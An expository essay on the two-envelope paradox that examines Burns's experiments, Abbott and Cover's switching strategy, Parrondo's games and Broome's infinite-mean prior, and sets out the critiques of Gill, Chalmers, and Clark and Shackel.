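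Burns suspected that people were more sensible than that and ran three experiments with psychology students. Each student imagined opening an envelope containing a given amount and chose whether to keep it or trade. The first experiment had 160 participants. The second had 235, of whom Burns analysed the 198 who correctly stated the most the other envelope could hold. The third had 103, of whom 86 passed the same check.

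| Experiment | What students knew about the amounts | Traded at the lower amount | Traded at $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | At most $200 | 80% (at $10) | 32% |
| 1 | No limit | 73% (at $10) | 56% |
| 2 | At most $200 | 65% (at $50) | 30% |
| 2 | At most $10,000 | 55% (at $50) | 60% |
| 3 | At most $200, all amounts equally likely | 58% (at $50) | 26% |
| 3 | At most $200, very low and very high amounts more likely | 25% (at $50) | 42% |

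Students were much less willing to trade $100 when the limit was $200. Burns thinks they were sensitive to where an amount falls in its distribution, and that they behaved roughly as Abbott and colleagues recommend. The reversal in the last row fits that interpretation, but the difference between 25 and 42 percent was not statistically significant. Burns also concedes that the diagrams shown to students in the third experiment could not describe both envelopes at once.

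The students responded to the limit, but probably in the wrong direction. If neither envelope can hold more than $200, x can be at most $100. With x spread evenly between $0 and $100, a player who sees $100 is twice as likely to find $200 in the other envelope as $50, so the other envelope is worth $150 on average. If x must be a whole number of dollars, $50 and $200 are equally likely and the average is $125. Either way, the player should trade. In whole dollars, keeping $100 is better only if the pair (50, 100) is more than twice as likely as (100, 200). A student might reasonably believe that about a particular host, but the instructions gave no reason to. In the third experiment, one group read that all amounts were equally likely, and only 26 percent of that group traded $100.

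As a group, the students gain somewhat by trading less at $100 than at $50. With the rates from the second experiment, and assuming nobody would trade $200, they would gain $8.75 on the pair (50, 100) and $15 on (100, 200). If the two pairs are equally likely, the average gain is $11.88. Switching at both $50 and $100 and keeping $200 would gain nothing on the first pair and $50 on the second, for an average of $25.

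Caution about losing money doesn't easily explain the pattern, since 60 percent of students were willing to trade the same $100 when the limit was $10,000. Few reported thinking that the odds were against them, as 92 percent in the second experiment put the chance of holding the larger amount at exactly one half. Students may have kept the $100 because it seemed high for a game with a $200 limit, and with x spread evenly up to $100, only a quarter of opened envelopes do contain $100 or more. But an amount near the top of what players usually see can still be worth trading, because the best rule depends on how likely x = 100 is compared with x = 50.

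## Whether the result answers the argument for always switching

Abbott believes that the strategy also resolves the paradox. In *Winning While Losing*, he explained the $10 example by "symmetry breaking". Before the player opens an envelope, the two envelopes are interchangeable, so switching makes no difference. Once the player has seen y and uses it to decide, the envelopes are no longer interchangeable, and switching helps over many games. The 2010 paper by Abbott and colleagues also attributes the gain to a broken symmetry.

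This is a fair description of the payoff formula, in which the gain on a pair is (x/2)[P(x) − P(2x)]. The player gains only by treating the two amounts differently, which requires looking in the envelope. But the explanation is incomplete, because someone who switches more readily from larger amounts also breaks the symmetry and loses money. The strategy gains because a decreasing P(y) gives up the smaller amount of a pair more often than the larger. The title of the 2011 paper by McDonnell and colleagues attributes the gain to "information asymmetry" instead, which is closer to this.

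### Ratchets, losing games and rebalanced portfolios

Abbott came to the two-envelope problem from research on Brownian ratchets. In a Brownian ratchet, particles jiggle at random on a sawtooth surface, with each tooth steep on one side and gentle on the other. The particles settle into the dips while the teeth are in place and spread equally in both directions when the teeth are removed. Neither state moves them in one direction on average, but alternating between the two does. The peak nearest each dip is on its steep side, so while the teeth are gone, more particles spread past where that peak was than past where the other was. They slide into the next dip when the teeth return.

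Harmer and Abbott (1999), in *Parrondo's Paradox*, used a ratchet to explain two gambling games that lose when played separately but win when a player alternates between them. In the usual version, the player wins or loses $1 each round. Game A is a fair coin toss. Game B uses a bad coin, which wins one time in ten, when the player's capital is a multiple of three, and otherwise a good coin, which wins three times in four. Each game is fair on its own, and in game B the capital is a multiple of three in 38 percent of rounds. If the player picks between A and B at random each round, that share falls to about 35 percent, so game B uses the bad coin less often and the player wins 51 percent of rounds. If the odds on every coin are slightly worse, each game loses on its own but the mixture still wins.

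Volatility pumping is an investment version. Suppose a stock is equally likely to double or halve each year. Its average return is 25 percent, the same 5/4 as in the envelope argument, but a good year and a bad year together leave the holder where he started. An investor who keeps half the money in cash and restores the even split every year multiplies the total by 1.5 in a good year and 0.75 in a bad one, a gain of 12.5 percent over the two years. Abbott called this a "toy model" that nobody could apply directly to the stock market.

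The proof for the envelopes uses none of these mechanisms. It needs only one random pick, one random decision and some subtraction. The player carries no capital from round to round and compounds nothing, and a fixed threshold between the two amounts produces a gain with no randomness after the pick. The strategy somewhat resembles Parrondo's games, since always keeping and always switching each gain nothing but a mixture of them can gain. However, the mixture must depend on the observed amount to gain anything, whereas a blind mixture of Parrondo's games wins. Game B already depends on the player's capital, while in the envelope game the player has to create the dependence by choosing P(y).

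McDonnell and Abbott list "Parrondo's principle" among the keywords of their 2009 paper, and Abbott called the result a breakthrough in that field. *Winning While Losing* leaves open whether one mathematical framework could include all these cases. Without such a framework, the analogies mainly explain how Abbott came to believe Cover.

### What is missing from the symmetry argument

The symmetry argument doesn't explain why $12.50 is the wrong expected value for the other envelope. If it were right, a player who found $10 should always switch, and keeping the $10, as the player does in 39 percent of games when P(y) = exp(−y/20), would be a mistake. The error is in the expected value of the other envelope given that y is 10, which the payoff formula doesn't involve because it averages over the two possible picks from one fixed pair. The strategy also requires opening the envelope, whereas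 the argument for switching applies to a closed one too.

Gill separates several problems that go by the same name. In the original, the envelope stays closed and the task is to find the faulty step in the argument. Proving that switching is pointless doesn't solve this problem, because everyone already agrees that switching is pointless. Gill thinks the faulty step depends on what the argument was meant to calculate. If it was the overall average amount in the other envelope, the probabilities of one half are correct but the amounts are wrong. If it was the average given y, the amounts are correct but the probabilities are wrong.

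Gill treats the opened envelope as a separate problem and discusses Cover's method only there, as an option for a player who has no prior. Another version of the paradox, from the logician Raymond Smullyan, doesn't use probabilities. A player holding y stands to gain y or lose y/2 by switching, but can equally say that the gain or loss is x, the smaller of the two amounts. Gill answers that "gain" and "loss" refer to different things in the two descriptions, which a switching function does not address.

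Hill's older argument gives a partial reply on Abbott's behalf. It shows that, because a random threshold works, the chance of holding the smaller amount can't be 1/2 for every observed amount y. This refutes the premise of the 5/4 calculation without Bayes' rule, but it doesn't refute every argument for always switching, because switching gains money on average whenever that chance is above 1/3.

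### Who pays for the gain

In Falkenblog's *Physicists 'Solve' Two-Envelopes Paradox* (2009), the blogger Eric Falkenstein raised a different objection to the 2009 result, that two people can't both come out ahead in a zero-sum exchange. He suspected that the simulations depended on a convenient choice of prior.

The payoff formula holds for each pair separately, so it does not depend on a particular prior for the amounts. For the pair (10, 20), switching with probability P(y) = exp(−y/20) after seeing y raises the player's average from $15 to $16.19 and lowers the average left in the other envelope from $15 to $13.81. The game has only one player, but if someone else received the other envelope, that person would lose on average exactly what the player gains.

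Falkenstein is right about a game in which two people hold the envelopes and must both agree to trade. If both use the same P(y), they exchange with probability P(10) × P(20), or 22 percent, whichever of them has the $20. An exchange is therefore as likely to hurt a player as to help, and both still average $15.

In the comments, Falkenstein worked out what happens when both people know the prior and reason about each other. Let x be uniformly distributed between $0 and $1. Nobody with more than $1 will trade. Someone with between 50 cents and $1 can then expect to trade only with a person who has half as much, so they refuse too. The same reasoning rules out trade between 25 and 50 cents, and so on down. But this regress requires another person who can refuse to trade, so it doesn't apply when a player can switch envelopes without anyone's consent.

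### The case for switching at every amount

Gerville-Réache (2014), in *Why do we change whatever amount we found in the first envelope*, argues that a player who has seen any amount y should switch, a conclusion most writers want to avoid. He agrees that swapping a closed envelope is pointless, but he thinks 5y/4 is a reasonable estimate for the other envelope once the player has seen y. In his view, two people holding the envelopes can each expect to profit from swapping because they have seen different amounts. He calls Cover's method "theoretically correct but actually unusable", since nobody can say in advance how far above one half the chance of success will be.

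A player who follows the argument always switches, and so gains nothing on average, whatever the two amounts are. With $10 and $20 in the envelopes, the argument estimates that switching will yield an average of $12.50 for a player who finds $10 and $25 for one who finds $20. These estimates average $18.75, but the actual average after switching is $15.

Gerville-Réache describes a repeated experiment that would justify his estimate. A host puts a fixed amount in one envelope and, at random, half or double that amount in the other. The player picks an envelope, and we count only the games in which the player finds the fixed amount. If that amount is $10, the other envelope is worth $12.50 on average, which matches the estimate. But the player also finds $5 in a quarter of games and $20 in another quarter. Switching gains $5 when the player finds $5 and loses $10 when the player finds $20,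 and the average gain over all games is zero. The estimate is wrong at $20, so even in this experiment the player shouldn't always switch.

His complaint about Cover's method is correct when applied to the chance of getting the larger envelope. It doesn't hold for money when the player knows a minimum amount c, because the player then has a guaranteed gain of c/4.

### Broome's prior

The hardest cases are priors under which switching has a higher expected value at every y. Broome's *The two-envelope paradox* (1995) described several of these paradoxical priors and concluded that nobody had yet solved the problem satisfactorily. In his best-known example, the pair (2ⁿ, 2ⁿ⁺¹) has probability 2ⁿ/3ⁿ⁺¹, for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The pair (1, 2) has probability 1/3, and each later pair is two-thirds as likely as the one before. The probabilities add up to 1, so the prior is proper.

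A player who sees $1 knows that the other envelope holds $2. For any larger y, the pair (y, 2y) is two-thirds as likely as (y/2, y), so the chance that y is the smaller amount is 2/5. The other envelope is worth

(2/5)(2y) + (3/5)(y/2) = 11y/10

on average. The player is more likely to lose than to win by switching, but still has an expected gain of 10 percent. Bayes' rule has done its work here, and there is no false assumption of even chances to correct.

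The mean of x is the sum of 2ⁿ × 2ⁿ/3ⁿ⁺¹, which equals (1/3)(1 + 4/3 + 16/9 + ...). The terms grow, so the mean is infinite. Every paradoxical prior has an infinite mean. If the mean were finite and the other envelope were worth more on average at every y, averaging over y would give the other envelope a higher mean than the one in hand. But the two means must be equal, because the envelope in hand was picked at random.

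### Switching only below $4

The following example, which is not from McDonnell and Abbott's paper, shows how an infinite mean affects comparisons between rules. Suppose the player knows Broome's prior and decides to switch on finding $1 or $2 but keep $4 or more.

The first comparison is with always keeping. On (1, 2) the player always switches and gains nothing on average. On (2, 4) the player always ends with $4, for an average gain of $1. On every larger pair the player keeps, so there is no gain. Since (2, 4) has probability 2/9, the overall average gain is 2/9 of a dollar, or about 22 cents.

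The table adds up the results by observed amount instead.

| Observed amount | Probability | Contribution compared with always keeping | Contribution compared with always switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1/6 | +1/6 | 0 |
| $2 | 5/18 | +1/18 | 0 |
| $4 | 5/27 | 0 | −2/27 |
| $8 | 10/81 | 0 | −8/81 |
| $16 | 20/243 | 0 | −32/243 |
| Each further doubling | 2/3 of the previous | 0 | 4/3 of the previous |

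The total gain over always keeping is again 1/6 + 1/18 = 2/9. Compared with always switching, every entry from $4 on is negative, because the player passes up an expected gain of y/10. These losses grow with each doubling of y, so their total has no limit.

But adding up the results pair by pair gives a different answer, because always switching and always keeping have the same average on any pair. The player who switches only below $4 should therefore be 2/9 of a dollar ahead of both.

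Adding by pair and adding by observed amount group the same cases differently. A player who always switches exchanges $4 for $8 with probability 2/27, which contributes +8/27 to the expected gain, and exchanges $8 for $4 with the same probability, which contributes −8/27. Adding by pair puts these two cases together, and they cancel. Adding by observed amount puts the gain in the $4 row and the loss in the $8 row, where a larger gain from exchanging $8 for $16 outweighs it. The loss that would cancel that larger gain is in the $16 row, and the pattern continues, so stopping after any row leaves out the loss that matches the last gain.

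Grouping makes no difference in a finite sum, or in an infinite sum if the gains and the losses each have a finite total. Here both totals are infinite, so the answer depends on the order of addition. If we group by the amount in the unopened envelope, the rule's advantage over always switching even grows without limit. The comparison with always keeping does not depend on the order because the two rules differ only at $1 and $2.

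The same is true of Cover's strategy. Under Broome's prior, switching with probability P(y) = 1/y after observing y gains an average of 25 cents over always keeping, whether the average is taken over pairs or over observed amounts. Compared with always switching, it gains 25 cents when averaged over pairs, but its loss grows without limit when averaged over observed amounts.

The rules can be compared without calculating expected winnings. A player who switches only below $4 has a 2/3 chance of finishing with at least $4, while a player who always switches or never switches has a 5/9 chance. For any other amount, the chance of finishing with at least that much is the same under all three rules. This is a good reason to prefer the $4 rule to always switching, even though a player who finds $4 could expect $4.40 from the other envelope.

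The gain over always keeping rises with the threshold. It is 8/27 for switching up to $4, 32/81 for switching up to $8, and 4/3 times larger with each further doubling. But raising the threshold without limit leads to always switching, which gains nothing on average for any pair. So no threshold is best, and the rule of switching whenever the other envelope is worth more on average, which works for known priors with finite means, fails here.

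### Deciding with infinite expectations

In his earlier paper, Chalmers treated the infinite case as odd but harmless. Each envelope can be worth more than the other "on average" if both averages are infinite, and any finite amount is disappointing compared with an infinite expectation. He later decided that this explained the expected values but didn't settle whether to switch.

Chalmers (2002), in *The St. Petersburg Two-Envelope Paradox*, considers two envelopes filled independently. For each one, a host tosses a coin until it lands heads and puts in $2ⁿ if that takes n tosses. Each envelope has an infinite expected value, so whatever finite amount the player finds in the first, the player would want to switch to the second. Yet before looking there is no reason to prefer either. Chalmers concludes that an option can have the higher expected value given each possible amount y in the first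 envelope without being better overall. For Broome's prior, this means that "I would switch whatever I saw" does not imply "I should switch without looking".

Clark and Shackel (2000), in *The Two-envelope Paradox*, thought that attributing the paradox to infinity was too easy. They constructed another paradoxical prior for which the expected gain from always switching is a finite 7/12 when summed by observed amount, zero when summed by pair, and −7/12 when summed by the amount in the other envelope. They argue that only the sum by pair is correct, because at every stage it includes each possible gain together with the equally likely loss.

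Clark and Shackel described a variant to show that infinite means alone don't explain the paradox. The host first fills the player's envelope, then puts half or double that amount in the other, with probabilities chosen to match their prior. The means are still infinite, but Clark and Shackel say the player should switch and will gain 7/12 on average.

This variant is a weak point in their case. Every combination of amounts has the same probability as in the original game, so for any given sum, the two envelopes are equally likely to hold at least that much. No record of the amounts, however long, could show which game the host was playing. It is hard to see why a player who cares only about money should switch in one game and be indifferent in the other. In *Decision Theory, Symmetry and Causal Structure*, Clark and Shackel reply to critics that the calculation should follow the order in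 which the host filled the envelopes. They compare this to Newcomb's problem, where what a choice indicates can differ from what it causes.

Those critics, Meacham and Weisberg, held that standard decision theory doesn't rank switching against keeping here, because the expected difference between the envelopes is undefined. Ackermans agrees that it is undefined but interprets the 7/12 as the average of the gains the player would expect after looking. A player can expect to want to switch later without having a reason to switch now. That seems a simpler diagnosis than choosing one order of addition as correct.

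McDonnell and Abbott's result still doesn't settle whether a player who finds $4 should switch. Chalmers accepts that a player who knows the amount in their envelope has an expected gain from switching. Clark and Shackel advise ignoring the amount unless it is $1, since looking and then switching every time is still a policy of always switching. They add that if two people held the envelopes and each paid a small fee to swap, at least one would lose.

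Economists often avoid the problem by assuming that money can be worth only so much to anyone. Gill finds this "a somewhat cheap way out", because the problem arises even when the amounts have a finite limit. Suppose the host uses Broome's prior but only its first forty pairs. The mean of x is then finite, at about $99,000, although more than half of all games use (1, 2) or (2, 4). Switching has a positive expected gain at every amount except the largest, about $1.1 trillion, which a player would see once in 44 million games. Always switching gains nothing on average because the loss at that amount cancels the other gains, but that loss would probably not occur in a million games. Gill concludes that expected values are a poor guide in such a game, even though every amount in it is finite.
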